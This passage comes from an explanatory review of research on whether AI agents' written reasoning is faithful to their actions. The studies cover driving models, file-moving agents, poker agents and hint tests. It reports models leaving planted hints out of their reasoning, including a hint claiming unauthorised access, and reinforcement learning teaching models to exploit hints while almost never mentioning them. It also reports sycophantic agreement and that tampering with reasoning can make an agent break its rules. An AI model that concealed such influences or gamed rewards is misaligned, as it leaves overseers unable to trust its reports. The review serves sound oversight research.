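Explanations also changed what the agents learned. In another experiment, the correct object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could find it using any of these features. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time.

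Lampinen and colleagues found no benefit when they gave agents the explanations as input instead of asking them to predict the text, perhaps because an agent can more easily ignore an input than a training target. Explanations unrelated to the current room did not help either. The useful explanations seem to have led the network to represent the features that mattered for the task.

In Lampinen and colleagues' work, the agent's predicted explanation is a side output, like the message from an ordinary decoder, so editing it would not change the action. Their method still greatly improved task accuracy. Causal Self-Talk made the message control behaviour but did not improve accuracy. Thought Cloning achieved both control and higher accuracy, but it used example thoughts that already contained a good solution.

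### Rewarding a driving model for consistent reasoning

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and text into movements for a robot or car, and many write out their reasoning first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves the action, from *faithful* reasoning.

Researchers first used 200 driving samples to compare versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, from before and after reinforcement learning. A human annotator judged whether the reasoning fitted each scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even when the reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse, so better driving was an unreliable sign of better reasoning.

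To train for faithfulness, the researchers gave the reasoning of their own driving model a fixed structure:

```
camera view ─> scene description ─> justification ─> manoeuvre ─> planned path
```

A model called Pinocchio checks whether each stage is consistent with the one before it. A fifth check compares the justification directly with the planned path, to catch cases where the car's path fits the named manoeuvre but not the reason for it. Pinocchio was trained on example traces labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against held-out labels was 87 per cent.

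The driving model was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 100,000 scenes. It was rewarded for planning a path close to an expert driver's, passing Pinocchio's checks and following the format. The table compares it with models that started from the same point but were trained on other rewards. The test scenes are all from Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States. Driving error is the average distance from the expert's path, and consistency is the share of traces that passed all five checks, as judged by Gemini.

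| Reward used in training | Driving error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Driving accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that predicts the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Swapped-reasoning tests | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio's checks and driving accuracy | 4.32 | 61.4% |

The Pinocchio-trained model was much better at ordinary driving than the starting model, but slightly worse than the model trained for driving accuracy alone. Its error was about 4 per cent higher than the accuracy-only model's by the figures in the table, though Foutter and colleagues give the difference as roughly 5 per cent. Training for accuracy alone also raised consistency by almost 16 points, so accuracy and consistency conflicted only slightly.

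A consistent trace can still be unfaithful, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that a faithful model must pass their checks, given a perfect judge, but not that a model that passes is faithful. Their choice of judge is another problem, because Gemini both supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and graded the results. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures more broadly, combining checks of agreement between reasoning and action with tests that intervene on the reasoning.

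The 1.6-fold gain comes from a test of rare hazards. Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to edit hazards into 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. A model fully succeeded if its reasoning and its planned path both responded to the hazard and the response matched the stated reason. The Pinocchio-trained model fully succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5, a publicly available driving model, in 4.6 per cent.

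Those percentages correspond to about five and three scenes, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The Pinocchio-trained model's path was an appropriate response in 31.8 per cent of scenes, but its reasoning was appropriate in only 18.2 per cent. In at least nine scenes, then, the car reacted to a hazard that the reasoning had not dealt with properly. The path must have depended on something other than the written reasoning, even after training for consistency.

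### Training language models to explain their behaviour

A language model can learn to describe what influenced it if researchers can check the description. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) checked a model's reasoning by using it to predict the model's answers. They gave the model each question twice, with and without a planted hint. A second language model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the hinted version and predicted the first model's answer to the version without the hint. If the simulator was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence more openly. Training then made the successful rewrites more likely and the misleading originals less likely.

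In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that most people would call the act wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still gave in to the user, but its reasoning now showed why. The training rewards the model for accurately reporting the user's influence but does nothing to remove that influence.

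On planted hints, the simulator's score rose by about 35 points. This score combines how often the simulator detects a hint that changed the answer with how often it correctly rules out one that did not. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87 per cent of influential hints, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Instructing models to reason faithfully achieved far less. Task accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, which Hase and Potts think they could avoid by also rewarding correct answers.

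The improvement carried over to hints and question sets that the model had not seen in training, but not much further. The score rose from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints *against* one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. This improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and on two of the four question sets the gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on hints did not help with the general changes, or vice versa. Other rewards for faithfulness have been even less successful, including one for an assistant that must decide whether to speak, which a later section describes.

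This is difficult partly because the correct explanation depends on the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers cannot prepare one set of correct explanations and reuse it, because training may change the decisions that the explanations describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some reassurance. In its experiments, mixing other data into the explanation training changed the model's behaviour, and the model's explanations changed to match.

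More varied training data may help with transfer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour.

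The trained models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which the training had not included. Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier gains as narrow and know of no earlier training of this kind that carried over to an entirely new setting. But when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the results were weaker and mixed. A supervisor who already suspects a cause could ask such a model about it, but should not count on the model to name a cause that nobody suspected.

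Researchers also disagree about whether these models have special knowledge of themselves. In the same project, Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict the behaviour of another model, Qwen3-8B, as well as Qwen3-8B could predict its own. By contrast, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports that a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, judged its own behaviour better than other models could. The researchers added an "observer" role to the model, which answers questions about what the model has done or will do, and trained it on questions with checkable answers. They then tested it on misbehaviour the training had not targeted, such as flattering the user or lying under pressure. The score is the probability that the observer rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776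 when the researchers simply asked the model about its behaviour. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, scored only 0.684 and 0.647.

The model never reads the observer's answers before it acts, so they cannot influence its action as a Causal Self-Talk message can. The experiments also tested only the observer's yes-or-no judgements, not the accuracy of its longer answers.

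## A file-managing agent that reasons in writing before each command

The agents in the previous section needed special training before they acted on what they wrote. Yao, Zhao and colleagues showed in *ReAct* (2022) that a large language model can write reasons and act on them after seeing only a few examples in its prompt. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have since built written reasoning into their models. None of this shows that the written reasons determine the next action. In 2026, Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether they do, using an agent that moves files.

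### Thoughts between actions

Most agents choose from a list of actions that affect their surroundings. Yao and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google, also let their agent write a *thought*. A thought doesn't change the surroundings or return an observation, but it stays in the text that the model reads before its next choice. The agent works in a loop of thought, action and observation. The researchers taught the model this loop by putting a few complete example runs in its prompt, including thoughts that people had written.

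One test used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. In this shortened run, the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop:

| Thought | Actions | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I need a knife first, probably from a cabinet, drawer or countertop. | Look in each place | There is a knife on countertop 2 |
| Now I take it. | Take the knife | The agent has the knife |
| Next I clean it at the sink. | Go to the sink, clean the knife | The knife is clean |
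| Now I put it on a countertop. | Go to countertop 1, put the knife down | The knife is on countertop 1 |

The researchers also gave the model the same example runs with the thoughts deleted. It found the knife but tried to clean it at a countertop, where the game returned "Nothing happens". It repeated the same few commands until the run ended. In a third version, the thoughts in the examples covered only the current goal. The agent wrote "I need to find a clean knife", picked up the dirty one and put it on the countertop unwashed. Yao and colleagues suspect this wording led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

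The table compares success rates for PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | Acting alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Household games (ALFWorld) | 45% | 71% |
| Shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) | 30.1% | 40.0% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia (Fever) | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA) | 25.7% | 27.4% |

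The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six sets of examples, but ReAct scored 48 per cent even with the worst set. Thoughts helped far more in the long interactive tasks than in the two Wikipedia tasks. On HotpotQA, the model did slightly better (29.4 per cent) when it reasoned without searching.

People could also steer the agent by editing its thoughts. In one failed ALFWorld run, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task.

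These comparisons don't settle why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the example runs resemble the test task. In the paper's experiments, neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explained the results.

### Reasoning as a built-in step

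Today's reasoning models need no example runs, because their developers train them to reason before answering. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, newer Claude models also reason automatically between tool calls (requests to run an outside program, such as a calculator). Users cannot turn the reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes reasoning between tool calls in that company's models. Anthropic used to recommend a separate "think" tool for this purpose, but now advises developers to use the built-in feature in most cases.

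Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates the loop with a question about how the revenue from 150 units at $50 each compares with the monthly average. The model reasons that it must multiply first and calls a calculator, which returns 7,500. It then reasons that it needs the average and queries a database, which returns 5,200. Finally, it compares the two figures. Apart from the training, this is the same loop of thought, action and observation as in ReAct.

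Reasoning takes time and money, so *When Should Agents Think?* trains agents to choose at each turn whether to reason. Developers must also decide whether to leave earlier reasoning in the prompt. Newer Claude models keep it by default. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that keeping it improves results, especially in software engineering and multi-step searches, and *DeepTool* (2026) found an improvement on all seven of its tests. But if an agent both writes new reasoning and keeps the earlier reasoning, a better score could come from either one.

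### Moving files while the locks change

Mouseli and Moayedi designed their experiment to separate the two. The full version of the file-moving chore from the first section has three log files and a fourth file, report.txt. The agent must archive every unlocked log file, leave any locked ones untouched, and have report.txt locked at the end. It has at most eight turns and issues one command in each.

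The first observation gives the state of every lock. As in the simplified version, a background program switches locks without giving the new setting. Here it switches the lock on a random file after the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands. The agent can use a turn to check a lock, or it can work out the lock's state from the history. Ordinary code can replay that history and recover every lock's state exactly, so the researchers always knew which moves were allowed.

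They used two small models with openly available weights, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each can give a command with or without reasoning first, so the same model can be tested both ways. The prompt contained no example runs, which avoids the main objection to the ReAct comparisons. In every condition, the researchers kept all earlier observations and commands in the prompt and varied only what else they kept.

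Their main measure is the violation rate:

```
        attempts to move or delete a locked file
V = ───────────────────────────────────────────────────────
     attempts to move or delete any file not yet archived
```

Trying to move a locked file breaks the rule, even though the file doesn't move. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B aimed 130 of its 570 attempts at locked files, so V was 22.8 per cent. In the table, a run counts as a success if the agent completed the whole task without touching a locked file. The "reply" is the short message that accompanies each command and often includes a brief note.

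| Condition | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3.5-9B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Reasoning, then erased | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning erased, replies kept | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Reasoning and replies kept | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

Most of the improvement came from writing the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, writing the reasoning and then erasing it before the next turn cut violations by 20.9 points, and keeping it cut them by only another 0.5. The agent archived more files when it reasoned, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing less. Reasoning also reduced violations in every other size of Qwen3 the researchers tried, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

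Keeping the reasoning mattered more in longer runs. With sixteen turns and seven lock switches, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent. This fits the results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* and *DeepTool*, which involved long tasks. The file agent always had a complete list of events, but if an agent's older observations are missing from its prompt, its notes may be the only record of them.

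Seeing its earlier reasoning can also prompt an agent to keep reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the chat format with plain text and showed Qwen3-8B only its past commands, it wrote almost no reasoning in 87 per cent of turns, apparently because it was copying the pattern in its history. Its violation rate was 17.7 per cent, compared with 7.6 per cent when it could see its earlier reasoning.

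When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, 106 of its 112 violations involving log files were at files whose last stated lock value was "locked" and had not changed since. The agent had the relevant fact in plain text and broke the rule anyway, so keeping track of changes was not its main difficulty, even though the task appears to be about that. It also checked locks more often without reasoning than with it, so a failure to check doesn't explain the violations. Reasoning seems to have helped it apply the rule as well as work out the current state.

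### Notes that go out of date

When the agent wrote no new reasoning, keeping its earlier notes reduced violations from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B, across 400 saved situations for each model. Part of the reduction came from caution. Qwen3.5-9B made 27 permitted moves of log files with its notes kept and no new reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and could read only its past commands.

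A note can also go out of date. The researchers found situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and compared its next command with and without a new announcement that the file's lock had switched. The table shows how often the agent moved the file in 75 such situations. Moving it after the switch breaks the rule because the file is then locked.

| Model | Reasons now? | Moves without the switch | Moves after the switch |
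|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 | 1 |

Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B hardly reacted to the announcement. Its old notes contributed to this, and when the researchers removed them, it moved the newly locked file only 10 times. Fresh reasoning made both models respond to it much more strongly, although Qwen3-8B still made 21 forbidden moves.

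One of the researchers read the reasoning behind all 21 errors. Each time, the agent had concluded that the file was unlocked, and that file's lock had already switched at least once earlier in the run. In eleven cases the agent wrote that the lock had switched "again" before reaching the wrong conclusion. In a repeat of the experiment, numbering the events, as in "Event after command 4", reduced these errors from 26 to 13. Although the reasoning was wrong, it led to the action, and a reader could have found the mistake by comparing the reasoning with the history.

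### Dots, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered or only its length. They took another 400 saved situations per model and replaced the text just before the command with rows of dots as long as the model's own reasoning, reasoning the model had written in a different run, or an accurate table of every file's lock and location.

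| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B: violations / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 (49%) | 21 / 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 / 58 (47%) | 21 / 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another run | 23 / 28 (82%) | 10 / 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table | 32 / 101 (32%) | 20 / 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 (6%) | 2 / 46 (4%) |

These percentages are not comparable with the main results, because the agents faced selected situations and always gave their most probable command.

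Dots made almost no difference, so extra length alone does not explain the benefit. But dots are an imperfect control for computation, because a model that writes real reasoning can also read back its intermediate results. Reasoning from another run, which was fluent and on topic but described the wrong locks, didn't help either.

The most surprising result came from the accurate table, which gave Qwen3-8B all the facts it needed. The agent still aimed about a third of its attempts at locked files. It almost stopped checking locks and made far more moves, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. Knowing which files were locked was not enough to make the agent leave them alone. In its own reasoning, the agent also worked out what to do about the locks, which the table did not include.

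### Acting on the wrong reasoning

In the swap experiment described in the first section, each pair of histories differed only in whether one log file started out locked. With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the file when it was locked. When it was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 45 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, and in the other pairs the agent's next command was something else. The researchers then gave each model the locked history together with the reasoning for the unlocked one, leaving the statement that the file was locked in the prompt. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41, almost exactly as often as when the file was unlocked. With the reasoning held constant, changing the history changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

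A harder set of pairs added one lock switch, so the agent had to work out the current state. Qwen3-8B again followed the borrowed reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 using its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number rose only from 7 to 12 of 303. That model seldom moved the file after a switch even when its own reasoning was about an unlocked file, so swapping in that reasoning was unlikely to make it move a locked one.

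This is strong evidence that the written reasoning can control the action. It also means that anyone who can tamper with the reasoning can make the agent break its rule, even if its input still contains the true history.

### Changing one line

Mouseli and Moayedi also made much smaller changes to the finished reasoning. They reversed plain statements about the file's lock, such as "beta.log is unlocked", and left the rest alone. Across the two models, only one of the 337 edited pieces of reasoning changed whether the agent moved the file.

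One example suggests why. After an edit, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)". The reasoning still listed report.txt as the only unlocked file, and the agent then locked it. The edit had changed a fact but not the plan based on it, whereas a full swap replaces both.

The edits made the agent more likely to move the locked file, but not by enough to change its command. On a logarithmic scale, the increase was roughly a quarter of that from a full swap. The edits also missed some statements, such as "it's unlocked" or a sentence about two files at once. Because the researchers edited the text after the agent had finished its plan, the result doesn't rule out that the original statement helped form the plan.

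A supervisor reading such a trace should therefore give most weight to the conclusion and the planned command. A false statement halfway through may not affect what the agent does next, and the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from correct statements, as Qwen3-8B did after repeated switches.

The result also complicates intervention tests, because if researchers change one sentence and the action stays the same, the agent may still be following the rest of the text. Lanham and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their test with inserted mistakes by letting the model rewrite everything after the mistake.

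Asking the agent a direct question is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. When the researchers asked whether the file was locked, the one-line edits shifted the model's answer, even though they almost never changed its action. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered such questions almost perfectly when the last stated lock value was still current, but it did worse than guessing when a switch had made that value out of date, because it tended to repeat the old value. The researchers also copied parts of the model's internal activity between the two versions of a history and found that the answer and the action depended on different parts of the prompt, so an agent's account of what it knows may not explain its actions.

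### Larger models and hidden reasoning

Both Qwen models are small and come from one developer, and the file task is short and artificial. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test whether a person or program monitoring the reasoning would catch violations. Reasoning can drive an action yet leave out something else that influenced the action, a problem the next section examines in poker-playing agents. Reasoning also lowers accuracy in some tasks, as a later section shows with an assistant that must decide whether to speak.

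Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat the swaps on some of the most capable models. Users cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, so researchers cannot compare how it acts with and without reasoning. Anthropic encrypts the full reasoning, tells developers to send it back unchanged, and checks that it still belongs to the same conversation. If someone alters the earlier history, the system can reject the request. Users can read at most a summary written by a different model, not the text that the agent used when it chose its action.

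## Poker-playing agents and the gap between reasoning and decision

The file-moving agents usually did whatever their written reasoning concluded, even when the researchers had copied that reasoning from another run. With poker, researchers can test an earlier step, whether the conclusion follows from the reasons written above it. In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and bets as up to five shared cards appear. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase the bet). The reasons for each choice involve a few numbers that a computer can check.

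*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) presents a poker simulator that works out a reference action for every decision. The simulator shows separately whether an agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether the agent's action matches that decision.

### A reference action for every decision

The reference action depends on two numbers. *Equity* is the share of the pot that a player can expect to win, which the simulator estimates by playing out the rest of the hand 500 times with random cards. *Pot odds* are the price of staying in:

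```
pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

fold    if equity < pot odds
raise   if equity > pot odds + 0.05
call    otherwise
```

With 30 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/40, so calling is profitable if the player expects to win more than a quarter of the pot. Wang uses this rule as a fixed point of comparison, not as a definition of perfect play. An agent that breaks it is not necessarily playing badly, because strong players also bluff and consider what opponents will do next.

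Four copies of the same model played poker at one table, each with a different prompt. One prompt called for only an action, another called for step-by-step reasoning followed by a line stating the decision, a third described a cautious but aggressive playing style, and the last gave a rule about equity and pot odds but prohibited written reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each played 200 hands. DeepSeek-v4-pro, which its developer trained to reason, played 50 because it was slower.

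### From the stated decision to the action

The agents that reasoned step by step almost always did what they said they would do. The table shows how often the action contradicted the stated decision, for each method the software used to identify that decision.

| Model | Decisions | Contradictions, decision inferred from prose | Contradictions, decision read from its own line |
|---|---|---|---|
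| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 387 | 26.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 441 | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 89 | 33.3% | 0.0% |

The higher figures come from software that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and usually took the last match as the decision. Agents often mention several actions before settling on one, so the software sometimes picked an action the agent had rejected. It also found no decision in 24 to 56 per cent of cases. A researcher who used only this method would have concluded that the agents ignored their reasoning about a quarter of the time.

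The agent's actions matched its decision lines almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because it wrote each action just after the decision line and only had to repeat it. A supervisor can still rely on that line to predict the action.

### A call where the rule says raise

To check the step from reasoning to decision, Wang ran another 50 hands with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent had to write its estimate of its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines. In one case it wrote, in effect:

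```
equity:     0.42
pot odds:   0.25
rule:       fold below 0.25, raise above 0.30, otherwise call
decision:   call
```

The agent should raise under the rule because 0.42 is well above 0.30. It calculated the threshold correctly but then decided that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it, although the rule doesn't require a significant difference.

The agent's action matched the reference in 60.6 per cent of 791 decisions. In 65 per cent of the errors that Wang could interpret, the agent had plausible numbers and the right rule but drew the wrong conclusion, as it did here. Another 19 per cent came from a badly wrong equity estimate, and 16 per cent were borderline cases. The agent therefore misapplied a rule in at most about a quarter of all decisions.

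In 97 per cent of the misapplications, the rule called for a raise and the agent did something more passive. The agent's stated equity was 0.22 above the threshold on average, so most of these were not close decisions. Poor arithmetic would probably have produced mistakes in both directions.

Wang's experiment measures validity, meaning whether the steps are sound, although Wang describes the gap as one of faithfulness. The agent may have called because it judged 0.42 to be too close to 0.30. Its explanation would then be faithful, and a reader could find the mistake in it. Alternatively, the model may generally tend towards caution and have written whatever justified a call. Wang did not test which explanation is right, but researchers could do so by deleting the hedging sentence, or by raising the stated equity to 0.60, and seeing whether the agent still calls.

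The next table shows how often each prompt led to the reference action. It leaves out the prompt about playing style.

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 53.1% | 55.9% | 60.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.0% | 56.9% | 52.8% |
| Rule supplied, no written reasoning | 54.6% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

The prompt undermines Wang's conclusion from the last row that agents know the rule but cannot apply it. Its instructions were to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds. An agent that called with an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.25 was following those instructions, but the simulator marked it wrong.

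Written reasoning raised Haiku's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to Gemini's. DeepSeek's figures come from fewer than 90 decisions per prompt. These scores measure agreement with a simple rule rather than chips won, so they are only a rough guide to task accuracy.

### Other gaps between knowing and doing

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported a "knowing-doing gap" in which agents reason soundly but don't act on that reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten of different suits, reasoned correctly that it should fold, and then raised.

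The researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models and had GPT-4.1-mini score them from 0 to 2. Scores for consistency between reasoning and action ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for OpenAI's o4-mini, so the gap was modest even in the smallest model. Part of that gap could come from GPT-4.1-mini misreading the prose, as Wang's phrase-matching software did. Scores for factual accuracy were much lower in the smallest model, at 0.18 in one version of poker and 0.30 in another. GPT-4o also made factual mistakes, such as calling a king and a ten a weak hand when the hand's equity was about 60 per cent.

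Both studies therefore found more fault with the reasoning than with carrying out the decision. They differ on what was wrong with the reasoning, since Wang's agent mostly had reasonable numbers. But Wang counted an equity estimate as accurate if it was within 0.15 of the simulator's, a generous margin when 0.05 separates a call from a raise.

Dai and colleagues first tried to fix the agents by training them on about 5,000 examples of expert reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The agents began to sound more like professionals but still played poorly. Letting them consult a poker solver, a program that computes strong actions and the relevant probabilities, improved their play and their explanations. The solver's calculation then determines much of the decision, and the agents' explanations can include the result without showing how the solver reached it.

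Agents' explanations may also be less reliable in harder situations. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared poker agents' explanations with their actions and with figures such as pot odds. Before any shared cards appeared, most explanations were consistent with these. Once the first three were on the table, many more explanations contained contradictions or left out relevant beliefs, and the rate then stayed about the same for the rest of the hand. The language models that judged the explanations were also less reliable in these later stages, so judging errors may account for part of the decline.

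An agent can also fail to act on information that it never writes down. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* looked for this in a grid world, where gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's location and other facts from the model's internal activity. They also inferred from the agent's past moves how much it valued each position. The gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best move available, given what the probes read:

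```
gap = expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief
    − expected value of the move taken, given the same belief
```

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards. Reasoning apparently helped the agent act on what it knew rather than giving it a clearer picture of its surroundings, since the probes located the agent *less* accurately after reasoning. The measure is rough, because the inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of the agent's new moves after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. In three further cases, the model chose to move in a direction blocked by a wall, but correctly reported when asked that the wall was there.

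Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes in a simplified poker game and two other games. In four of five tests, the probes identified hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the model did when asked. The researchers then altered the model's internal activity to represent an opponent's card as stronger. In poker, gpt-oss-20b's play moved in the expected direction only about half the time, no better than chance. Like the ordinary decoders described earlier, a probe may find information that the network isn't using. These agents also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and the grid-world agent's gap was larger under that condition.

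### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A poker agent could write a valid argument and act on it, even if its decision was partly influenced by something it never mentions. Researchers test for this by planting hints in questions. In the original experiments, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks with a hint towards a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for hinted answers they reviewed, only one mentioned the hint.

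Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in data attached to the question, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41 and 19 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

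More recent figures are higher but vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

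Models acknowledged hints that gave a user's opinion 54 per cent of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 36 per cent. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Helpful hints may be easier to leave out because the model can also defend the suggested answer with ordinary reasoning.

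The rate at which models acknowledge hints depends on who or what decides that a hint was acknowledged, so the rise from 25 or 39 per cent to almost 90 cannot be read as a measure of progress. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The test also covers only answers that a hint changed, so it yields few cases if a model rarely follows hints.

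These differences matter less than whether a reader sees the reasoning or only the answer. Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Short answers may also simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, people who see only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

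### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that the effect of written reasoning depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time in a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time in three easier sets of questions. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning, presumably because they could answer more questions without it.

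*The belief-action gap in language model agents* includes a recent version of the truncation test. The researchers interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. In the median decision, its choice stopped changing 49 per cent of the way through the reasoning. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, it had nearly always settled on that choice already, typically more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

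So about half the reasoning came after the choice had settled, but later reasoning could still change it. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent. Even at 95 per cent or more, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice less than 10 per cent of the time. Borrowed reasoning also changed the moves, as it did for the file-managing agent.

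Planted mistakes have much less effect when the model can correct them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models at five points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and unrelated text, then let the model continue eight times after each alteration. They counted a model as recovered if a majority of the eight attempts reached the right answer, and in most conditions the models nearly always recovered. The two strongest models stayed above 99 per cent accuracy even after five wrong steps with reasoning in between.

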